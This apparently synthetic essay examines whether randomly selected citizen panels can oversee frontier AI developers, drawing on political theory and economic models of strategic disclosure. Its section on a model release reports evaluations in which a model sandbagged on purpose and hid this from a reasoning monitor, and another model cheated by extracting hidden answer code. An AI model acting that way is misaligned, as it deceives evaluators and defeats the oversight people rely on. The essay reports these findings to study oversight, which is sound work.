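# Lay oversight of frontier AI companies: can non-experts check technical elites?

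## Lay oversight of frontier AI and the gap in expertise

In lay oversight of frontier AI, people without technical training review decisions at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some reformers want ordinary citizens to advise these companies, and others want citizens to be able to stop them. Both proposals face the objection that citizens could not assess the technical evidence themselves and would get much of it from the company they oversee.

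### What frontier developers decide

A frontier developer decides whether to train a new model, whether to release it, to whom, and with which abilities restricted (the public version might, for example, refuse to help with hacking). If something goes wrong, the company decides whether to pause, and later whether it is safe to resume. Test results inform all of these decisions, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who will bear that risk.

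At present, company executives mostly vouch for the safety of their own systems. In Britain, regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In the United States, the heads of the frontier companies signed a voluntary White House accord on self-regulation in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing before deployment. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that the companies fund this authority and modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Austin argues that FINRA works because a government agency supervises it, but the new authority has no such supervisor.

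The argument for outside control is partly about consent. Austin quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and answers that nobody elected him to make that trade. Polls suggest that many Americans agree with Austin. In one that Austin cites, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These figures show that people want somebody outside the companies to be in charge, but not that they want panels of randomly chosen citizens to do it. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, cautions that polls give only a broad indication of what people would think of any particular regulator.

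An argument for outside control supports control by people outside the technical and economic elite only if the usual overseers share the companies' leanings. Austin thinks they do, since officials in Washington and company executives both gain from acceleration. Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, raises a similar doubt about hired experts, arguing that evaluators who are hired by the companies and use risk thresholds the companies define cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

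### Lay bodies and the powers they might hold

A lay body is a decision-making or oversight group whose members are not chosen for technical expertise. Juries and most parliaments are lay bodies. Many newer proposals rely on sortition, which means choosing members by lottery, often with adjustments so that the group resembles the wider population in traits such as age and education. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen in this way that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 of them by November 2021.

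How much a lay body needs to know depends on its powers. Members of an advisory body need to know the least. They have to form a considered view, but if they get it wrong, decision-makers can decline to follow it. This is also the weakness of advice, because decision-makers can reject good proposals too. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, brought together 150 people chosen by lottery. Over seven sessions they produced 149 proposals, which the president had promised to pass on "without a filter". According to Ter-Minassian (2025) in *Democratizing AI Governance*, the government's 2021 law weakened several of the main proposals, and most never took effect in their original form.

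In an audit, someone with access to the underlying records or systems checks whether claims are true or rules were kept. Auditing requires the most technical skill of the three powers, because an auditor has to know which records should exist to notice that one is missing. Audit findings are also not binding. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that expert testers without other tools behind them "can't change companies' behavior".

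A veto is the power to stop or suspend a decision, but not to write a different one. Its holder doesn't need to know how to draft rules or design tests, but does have to decide in time whether to approve or block a model. Wrongly approving one releases a dangerous model, and wrongly blocking one withholds a useful model. No one is there to correct the veto holder's mistakes, as a decision-maker can correct an adviser's. Professionals can carry out the audit while a lay body holds the veto, but the lay body then has to know how far to trust the professionals.

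### Three gaps between the overseer and the company

People who doubt lay oversight usually say that the members "wouldn't understand", which treats three different problems as one. The first is expertise asymmetry, where the company understands the technical evidence and the overseer does not. The second is information asymmetry, where the company has facts that the overseer has not seen, whether or not the overseer could understand them. The third is agenda control, where the company, or whoever convenes the body, chooses the question.

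In a hypothetical case, a developer asks a panel of twenty citizens to approve the release of a model. The developer reports that the model tried to get around its restrictions in 2 of 1,000 test runs. At first the panelists don't know whether that is a lot, or whether a model might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. A few weeks of decent teaching would largely fill these gaps in their knowledge.

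Now suppose the company also ran 300 longer tests, the model got around its restrictions in 27 of them, and the report leaves all 300 out. The omission may be in good faith, since the engineers may consider the longer tests unrealistic. The panel's new training helps a little, because members now know to ask whether there were other tests. But they have to take the answer on trust, and so would a professor of machine learning in their position. They could check it only if they had the right to inspect the records or to send someone who can.

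Suppose finally that the panel gets all the records and understands them. The company began training a larger successor three months ago and already uses the current model in its own research, but it ask the panel only whether to release the current model. Teaching the panel members more or giving them more documents would not fix this. The panel would need the right to choose its own questions, or a rule listing the decisions that must come before it.

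Full access also fails without training, because an untrained panel cannot interpret the test logs it receives.

Even AI companies don't fully understand their own systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Prospect's *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (2026) contrasts this with the position of bankers in 2008, who at least knew their own products. Some of the apparent gap in expertise is therefore ignorance that both sides share. This doesn't make the panel's job easier, but it weakens the company's claim that the panel should simply defer.

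### Weber's dilettante

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic statement of the worry in his early twentieth-century writing on bureaucracy. He compared a political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. The master has formal authority, but the official knows the files, the precedents and what is feasible, so the master tends to sign what the official has prepared. Weber thought this held whether the master was a parliament, a people with the power of referendum, or a king, and that an absolute monarch was in some ways the most helpless of all. He added that bureaucracies increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. The editorial introduction to *The Anthropology of the State* makes the more general point that governing something requires knowing it, and that trained experts have that knowledge.

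Weber saw some room for lay control of officials, though he is often cited as if he had proved it hopeless. In his 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, he divided officials' power into technical know-how, which comes from training, and official information, which comes from working inside the administration. His remedy mainly addressed access to information, and he did not expect members of parliament to become engineers or accountants. He argued that parliament should have a right of inquiry, with the power to inspect documents and, where necessary, question officials under oath before a committee.

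A frontier developer is harder to oversee than Weber's official, who was at least formally a subordinate and whose files belonged to the state. The developer is a private company that owns the models, the test results and the computers that hold them. A lay body would have only the rights to these that a law or contract gave it.

### Rubber stamp, blind refusal, or ordinary government

Critics can argue that a lay veto protects people only if it falls more often on dangerous models than on safe ones. Members who can't weigh the evidence will vote on something else, such as how much they trust the company's presenter or how worried they were when they arrived. A trusting panel will then approve every model, and an anxious one will reject every model. In both cases the panel is no more likely to veto a dangerous model than a safe one, so vetoing models at random at the same rate would work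 as well and cost less.

Ter-Minassian, who ends up favouring a mixture of expert and public control, gives further arguments for expert control. Scientists establish truths by testing, which a majority vote cannot replace. Democratic procedure gives everyone an equal voice, even though some people know much more than others. AI also moves faster than deliberation does. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiological expertise took precedence over public opinion in the decision to impose lockdowns. This example seems to me to give the conclusion little support, because epidemiologists supplied the forecasts, but the people who ordered the lockdowns were mostly ministers with no training in epidemiology.

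Defenders of lay control start from that kind of case. Voters choose governments, ministers direct departments full of specialists, judges rule on patents and medicines, and jurors weigh forensic evidence. Robert Dahl, the American political scientist, examined the question for nuclear strategy in 1985. He rejected what he called guardianship, or rule by a small group of better-qualified people. According to Prospect's summary, he argued that experts are not necessarily equipped to make moral and political judgments, and that there is no reason to assume guardians will be benevolent or disinterested.

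But the existence of lay control does not prove that it works. Prospect lists some failures: few British MPs understood the financial derivatives behind the 2008 crash, and few lawmakers on either side of the Atlantic grasped the bulk surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Dahl conceded that citizens had never really controlled nuclear weapons.

Non-experts who manage to control experts rarely work alone. Ministers have civil servants, judges hear lawyers from both sides, and voters have opposition parties and a press. These precedents support the claim that lay people can check experts when they have sources other than the experts they are checking, which is narrower than what defenders of lay oversight sometimes claim. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone could supply such sources to a panel on frontier AI when a few companies hold so much of the evidence.

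### Proposals for randomly selected bodies

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) sketches the most detailed American proposal, a People's AI Constitution Council. An AI "constitution" is a document of values and directives that a company trains its model to follow. The council would be a representative group of 100 randomly selected citizens serving for two years. They would not draft constitutions, but would choose three from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public with 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore the result, but would then lose access to federal contracts that require one of the chosen constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to give up those contracts, but this is a guess about how much the contracts are worth to them.

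The Council would receive a three-month briefing to address its lack of expertise. Experts in government and industry would compile the materials, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, playing a central role, so the gap in information would largely remain. Accepting public submissions would loosen control of the agenda somewhat. The companies would still decide whether to train and release models, while the Council would decide how those models ought to behave.

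Other proposals are global. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a world assembly to set the boundaries of AI, alongside local assemblies to write specific policies. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) offered a faster version in three tiers. The companies' own chatbots would first consult a large part of humanity, people would then deliberate online, and national assemblies would finally feed into a global one. No court could enforce the outcome. Landemore grants that a few companies would still control the models doing the consulting. Her September essay with Tang goes further towards oversight by proposing an assembly, independent of companies and governments, that would help set the pace of development.

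*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that launched in 2024 with a focus on climate and planned to turn to AI in early 2026. Political theorists have designed stronger bodies for other purposes. Samuel Bagg's citizen oversight juries would answer one narrow question after hearing two opposed sides. John McCormick's People's Tribunate would exclude elites and hold a veto.

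The bodies that have met were consultative. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random numbers about fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. Tang recalls that it then chose 447 people to deliberate in tables of ten. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists American efforts such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI. The companies have also run pilots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. But Landemore notes that Anthropic wrote its new constitution of January 2026 without a comparable public process.

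In November 2026, another advisory panel, made up of around 150 randomly selected EU citizens, gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic resilience, with AI among the topics, and the Commission said they would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Press coverage from October to early December shows no randomly selected body with binding power over a frontier developer. The bill under discussion in Washington, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside the companies, Broadband Breakfast reports.

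## Which parts of a frontier AI decision a lay body can judge

A decision to release a frontier model involves several smaller decisions that require different kinds of knowledge. OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model in August and September 2026 is a useful example because the company published its findings and reasons in stages.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities at two levels, High and Critical. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

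In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra OpenAI's first Critical model and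 judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, reserving the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

Anyone who wanted to check this decision would have to answer five kinds of question.

| Kind of question | What it asks about Astra |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can Astra break into well-defended systems by itself? |
| Validity of the tests | Could the tests have revealed that ability, or its absence? |
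| Acceptable risk | How much risk of a severe attack are the benefits worth, and who bears it? |
| Rule-keeping | Did OpenAI do what its own framework required, at the time it was required? |
| Conflict of interest | Did money or competition sway the people who decided? |

### What each question takes to answer

Judging capability is a job for security researchers. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Results were more mixed at Irregular, an outside security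 lab, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Lay readers can see that these results support different conclusions. To reconcile them, they would have to know whether OpenAI's browser was as well defended as Irregular's toughest targets, which takes experience in breaking into software. They would also have to decide whether one browser and one operating system count as the "many" systems in the definition, which is partly a question of how to interpret a rule.

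Judging the tests takes more knowledge of measurement than of hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that the score is too high. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. A harder problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. When testers told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. OpenAI's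 *Safety overview* (2026) points out that these tests instructed Astra to evade detection, so the results are evidence of its ability to do so rather than its tendency to.

Lay people can understand some weaknesses in tests with almost no training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when the model acts over many steps. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after decoy targets in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A juror can understand that warning, but it takes a specialist to work out how much less confident to be because of it.

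The word "sufficiently" raises the question of how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor, and further filters back up the refusals. Whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on what could go wrong. OpenAI assessed scenarios including an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance with multibillion-dollar consequences. Most of the people such attacks would hurt have no say in OpenAI's decisions. But the restrictions also hurt people who repair software, because they need some of the same abilities as attackers. Under the standard restrictions, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack, compared with 92% for users in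 OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The choice of whom to admit to the programme therefore affects both who is protected and who is endangered. An engineer who understands an attack in detail has no special authority on how much danger a hospital should accept. To judge whom to admit, members need plain estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is, and some knowledge of who would gain and who would suffer.

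To check whether a company kept its rules, jurors need the text of the rules, a dated record of what happened, and patience. If they could get the logs and emails, they could find out whether the company's safety advisers made a recommendation before its leaders decided; whether all work that broke the new security rules stopped, and on what day; and when anyone at OpenAI first had evidence that Astra might be Critical. That last date matters because a Critical model needs safeguards while the company is still developing it. Jurors could not check in the same way whether the company had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, because that part of the framework brings back the question of how much risk is acceptable.

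Judging whether there was a conflict of interest takes the least technical knowledge but may require the most private information. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The group consists of OpenAI staff, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the 2025 version of the framework did not name them. An overseer would want to know what the group recommended on Astra, whether anyone dissented, who stood to gain from a September release, and whether the company had been stricter in similar cases with less money at stake. The public facts do not settle whether commercial interests influenced the decision. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and gave the model a label that brings extra obligations, which counts against a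 simple rush to market, but a company can also profit from advertising how powerful its product is. Even a proven conflict would not establish that the release was a mistake.

### Bagg's argument for narrow questions

On this sorting, a lay body can best judge questions about acceptable risk, rule-keeping and conflict of interest. Samuel Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* gives a reason to narrow that list further. Bagg thinks most people can handle difficult political questions in a well-designed setting, but lawmaking has no fixed subject matter, and money or attention spent on one policy is not available for another. Legislators therefore have to weigh trade-offs across many fields at once, and Bagg thinks even the most gifted would need years of training to form independent opinions on all of them.

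Long training gives control to whoever provides it. Bagg points to professional regulators who rely on an industry for information and end up favouring its interests, and sees no reason why citizens chosen by lot would resist this any better. Members who serve for years also form factions and start to think about their careers, so they gradually lose the independence that made them attractive.

Bagg considers the usual remedies and finds that each moves the problem somewhere else. Shorter terms make members more dependent on the staff who guide them. Dividing the work by topic leaves somebody to set priorities between topics out of public view. Pairing the citizens with an elected chamber lets political parties take over as their guides. Bagg counts this as an improvement, since parties at least contest the agenda openly, but members would still have to judge whole laws.

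Bagg still wants to use lotteries because they close three routes of influence. Nobody can arrange for friendly people to be chosen. A company can't tempt jurors with a future job in the industry the way it can tempt career officials. And jurors don't share the habits and blind spots of a political class. He borrows a point from Peter Stone, another theorist of lotteries: a random draw excludes every reason for picking a person, including the good ones, so it makes sense only where excluding bad reasons matters more than using good ones.

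These advantages remain if the task is small. Bagg estimates that jurors need days of preparation, rather than years, to decide whether one decision broke an existing legal standard. The two sides can supply most of that preparation, and because both are openly partisan, neither can pass off its account as neutral. Bagg also thinks it is easier to judge whether a decision was wrong than to judge what would have been best. For example, people who disagree about the best way to auction broadcasting rights can still be certain that it does not involve bribing the auctioneer.

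Bagg claims only that some oversight bodies of this kind would do more good than harm, and that each proposal needs its own assessment. Even a short briefing can persuade as well as inform, so a small task reduces the danger of manipulation but does not remove it.

### The citizen oversight jury

A citizen oversight jury would sit for a few days or at most a few weeks. The organisers would draw its members at random from the population and require them to serve, because a panel of volunteers would over-represent people who like politics. Advocates for each side would argue one yes-or-no question: have the opponents of an official decision shown that the officials favoured a private party at the public's expense?

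Lawmakers would settle the remaining details separately for each field. A case might start when an outside group with a recognised stake appeals, or every decision above a certain size, such as a large merger or defence contract, might go to a jury automatically. Bagg suggests that the burden of proof could also vary. Challengers to a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the winner actively manipulated the officials, while challengers to a merger might only have to show some harm to the public interest. A finding against the officials could cancel the decision or just send it to judges, experts or legislators to reconsider. Bagg expects the threat of review to matter more than the verdicts, because officials have a reason to behave well if they know a jury may examine their decision.

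Bagg designed this jury to review public officials, but OpenAI's own leaders decided to release Astra, so there was no official ruling to challenge. However, he mentions proposals to apply the same principle to private power, including Gordon Arlen's citizen tax juries, which would investigate and punish tax avoidance by the very rich. A law could extend the idea to AI companies by sending every release of a Critical model to a jury. The jury might decide whether a challenger had shown that OpenAI kept using Astra in ways that its security rules forbade, or that its leaders overrode their safety advisers for commercial reasons. Both questions have yes-or-no answers and depend more on records than on computer science.

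Such a law would have to slow the company down or start the jury process early. OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, which is too little time for even the quickest jury. But the first public warning came 27 days before the release, so a jury could have sat in time if the warning had triggered the case.

### The dispute over wider powers

Much of Bagg's case comes from critics of lottocracy, a proposal to have citizens chosen by lot make laws. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick argued in 2021 that lobbyists would pursue citizen legislators as eagerly as elected ones, and that members who never face re-election would have less reason to resist. *Constituency Juries* (2025) sets out their argument that the time and teaching ordinary people would need expose them to capture, and stresses that the argument doesn't assume such people are unable to learn. Bagg also draws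 on Umbers, who worried in 2021 that the staff who guide a citizen legislature would become powerful and attract lobbyists of their own.

Bagg accepts these criticisms of legislatures but denies that they apply to juries. His reply is strong on careers and favours, since there is little time to build relationships with jurors who sit for two weeks. It is weaker on information, at least for frontier AI, because an advocate arguing against OpenAI needs evidence, and OpenAI holds most of it.

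Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher, asks why citizens who were not drawn in the lottery should defer to those who were, since they did not choose them and cannot remove them. Bagg's model avoids part of this objection because it drops the claim that a panel speaks for the public. Jurors get their authority from being neutral in someone else's dispute, as in a criminal trial. That answer is reasonable if the panel is deciding whether OpenAI broke a rule, but poor if it is deciding what level of danger everyone must live with, because then it matters whether the panel resembles everyone. Bagg notes that a fully representative sample typically requires thousands of people, too many for a real discussion.

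Alexander Guerrero, the philosopher who has done most to defend lottocracy, would let citizens decide that larger question. He thinks elections already fail because voters know too little about policy to hold politicians to account, and interest groups then capture those politicians. He would create separate assemblies for single issues, whose members would learn from experts before making law. According to *Constituency Juries*, Guerrero's 2024 book proposes to limit corruption by paying members well and putting barriers between them and outside interests. The article argues that these measures would probably not be enough, because similar ones have a mixed record with elected politicians.

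Bagg and Guerrero agree that ordinary people could learn what they need, but disagree about whether anyone could teach them for that long without steering them. This is awkward for frontier AI because the public has its strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is also the most open-ended of the five questions. Bagg's argument counts against giving that question to a jury unless someone first narrows it to a choice between a few defined options.

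### Values inside the technical findings

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that experts cannot settle the facts and leave the values to others. This challenges the sorting so far, which relies on that separation. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he reasoned, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

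Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting a claim about it, again on evidence that somebody has judged sufficient. Heather Douglas later extended his argument to earlier stages of research, such as deciding how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample. A probability given to a minister or a jury may therefore already depend on many such choices.

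Astra's biology tests provide a clear example. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, with a warning line at 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows, and that score was 90%. Both figures are accurate. Preferring the higher one makes sense only if missing a dangerous ability would be worse than raising a false alarm.

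Setting the lines takes the same kind of judgement. One test for Critical biological ability asked Astra to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein, as a stand-in for designing a dangerous new organism. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the line was at 0.60. OpenAI admits that setting this line was difficult, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra would have crossed a line set at 0.35. On another test, predicting whether altered viruses would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a line of 0.600. Astra crossed none of the four lines, so OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology.

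These examples weaken the division between technical questions and questions of acceptable risk, but they don't make it useless. A panel can't supervise every researcher who classifies an ambiguous result, but it could say beforehand which kind of mistake it fears more. A rule could also require experts to report any choice that would reverse a finding, so that the panel would see both the 63% and the 90%. Experts would still have to turn a general preference for caution into a threshold of 0.60 or 0.50, and the panel would struggle to tell whether they had done so faithfully.

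### When experts cannot settle the facts

Experts sometimes fail to produce a usable figure. In June, METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

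METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR considers none of these figures robust. It published all three, roughly as Jeffrey recommended, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on how cheating is counted.

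Better-trained overseers would not have got a firm number from the same data, but they could have drawn a conclusion by other means, as METR did. From OpenAI's scores on other tests and the long-term trend in AI abilities, METR inferred that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. A lay panel could not have made that inference, but it could have noticed that the inference relied partly on figures from the company under review, and that OpenAI had a right to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When the evidence is this uncertain, a decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof, and lawmakers can assign that burden without knowing any computer science.

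### Who writes the question

The narrower the question put to a jury, the more it matters who chooses it. Jurors could be asked whether OpenAI kept to its framework when it released Astra, whether any company should sell a model with these abilities, or whether OpenAI should have restarted a large training run on 28 August, days before the release. The same jurors could answer yes to the first question and no to the other two. If the law allowed only the first, juries could clear the company release after release without ever discussing whether the framework was any good.

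This is a bigger problem for AI companies than for the officials Bagg has in mind. His jurors can accept the legal standard as given because a legislature has set it. OpenAI wrote the standard it applied to Astra and can change it. Whether a company followed its rules is among the easiest questions for a lay body to judge, but the answer is less useful if the rules are weak.

Bagg concedes that lawmakers might design a jury in a biased way, but replies that every form of oversight runs this risk. That is true, but it shows only that juries are no worse than the alternatives. He also expects most of the agenda to come from accusations by outside groups or anonymous government sources, rather than from permanent staff. But outsiders can accuse a company only of what they know about. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had restarted its training run four days earlier.

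He himself worries most that each new body with a veto makes reform harder and protects the status quo. A veto that covered only AI releases would protect an odd status quo, in which only the developer can use the model.

A body that sat for longer would have more say over its own agenda. Bagg allows for citizen panels that scrutinise a whole agency for several months. *Constituency Juries* proposes similar panels for elected representatives. About 50 citizens would deliberate for a week, then question their representative every month during overlapping three-month terms, with the power to censure or to trigger a recall election. A panel like this, attached to OpenAI, could have asked in August what the company intended to train next. But its members would need more teaching than a two-week jury, and would come to depend more on the people who taught them.

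## Briefings from the company being overseen

A company can steer a panel's decision without lying in its briefings. It can describe a result vaguely, leave out a test, choose a test that it expects to pass, or hand over more material than anyone could read. Economists have worked out how far such tactics can sway a listener. Most of their theories assume that the listener knows exactly what the speaker wants and reasons about it perfectly. No real panel does this, but the tactics can work even on such a listener, so better reasoning alone would not protect a panel.

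### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose that a panel decides how widely a company may release a model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (no restrictions). Only the company knows how safe the model is, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel wants the release to match the model's safety. The company wants a wider release, by an amount b, because it collects the revenue and other people bear some of the risk. If b is 0.05 and the model's safety is 0.40, the company wants a release of 0.45. Economists call what the company tells the panel cheap talk, because the company can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

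An exact number would be useless here. If the panel believed it, the company would add 0.05, the panel would learn to subtract 0.05, and the company would add more. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the company can be credible if it is vague. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the company divides the scale into intervals and reports only which interval the model falls in. To exaggerate, it would have to report a higher interval, and the resulting release would be wider than even the company wants.

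*Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching notes (Wolitzky 2024), works through the case where all levels of safety are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred release. A company exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b. The total must be 1 and w must be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

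With b at 1/20, three intervals fit (the formula gives 0.6) and four don't (1.2). The boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, so the company can say "dangerous", "doubtful" or "fairly safe". The panel responds with releases of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. "Fairly safe" covers more than half of the scale, so the company would use the same words for a model at 0.50 and a model at 0.99. The company can report danger more precisely than safety because the panel has less reason to doubt an admission of danger. Even so, these three vague messages remove about four-fifths of the panel's uncertainty, measured as variance. With b at 1/4, the formula for two intervals gives exactly 1, and it must be below 1 for them to fit, so the company has only one message and the panel learns nothing from it.

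Three messages is also the most the panel can hope for. Wolitzky notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the company's statements carry no information and the panel ignores them. If the company wants a yes whatever the facts are, every equilibrium is of this kind. A vote on whether to release a model comes close to this case, unless the company fears an accident enough to want the panel to reject its most dangerous models.

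A panel might do better to ask for a comparison than for a rating. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and wants to make a sale but doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller gains nothing by lying about which is better, so the customer can believe the comparison, and buys with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. A panel could ask which of two risks worries the company more. But Wolitzky is unsure whether such results hold if the seller slightly prefers one answer, and a company might well prefer to talk about the risk that is cheaper to fix.

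### Evidence that the company can hold back

Companies usually face consequences for lying outright, such as a fraud case. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of theories in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

This restriction helps the panel a great deal. Suppose a company has a verified safety score from 0 to 10, which it may show or keep secret, and the panel knows the score exists. If the panel treated silence as an average score of 5, every company with a 6 or more would show its score. Silence would then mean a score of 5 or less, so the panel would lower its guess to about 2.5, and companies with a 3, 4 or 5 would want to show theirs too. This would continue until only a company with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by showing it.

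Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that a salesman will disclose everything relevant to a customer who assumes that anything held back is bad. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time. A lay panel could make the customer's assumption without training in computer science.

But the panel has to know the company has something to disclose. In Milgrom's model, the customer can verify even the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom admitted was an extreme assumption. He suggested a version in which the customer can't tell how much evidence the salesman has, but did not explore it. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed a problem of this kind in 1985. In his theory, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news keep quiet.

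A company can hide more bad results when the panel overseeing it is less sure which tests it ran. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company ran a certain test, all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the company wants the panel to think as well of the model as possible. The company will then withhold any score below 0.41, and the panel will estimate the score at 0.41 when it hears nothing. If the panel is 90% sure that the company ran the test, the company can hide only scores below 0.24, and at 99% only those below 0.09. The panel's estimates are right on average, but in the 50% case it treats a model that scored 0.05 as if it had scored 0.41, and it marks down an honest company that never ran the test. A complete list of the tests a company has run would therefore help a panel even before anyone explained the results.

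### Tests that the company designs

A company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, but they decide which witnesses to summon and which forensic tests to order. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses a prosecutor and a judge to study a persuader who chooses what to investigate but reports every result in full. If the paper's numbers are applied to a company and a panel, both initially believe that a model has a 30% chance of being safe. The panel approves the model if the test raises its estimate to at least 50%. The company wants approval whether or not the model is safe.

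Suppose 30 of 100 such models are safe and 70 are unsafe. The panel would reject them all without a test, and would approve only the 30 safe ones with a perfect test. The company gets the most approvals from a flawed test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Then 30 safe and 30 unsafe models pass. A model that passes has an even chance of being safe, which is just enough for the panel to approve it. The panel therefore approves all 60, even though it knows exactly how and why the company designed the test.

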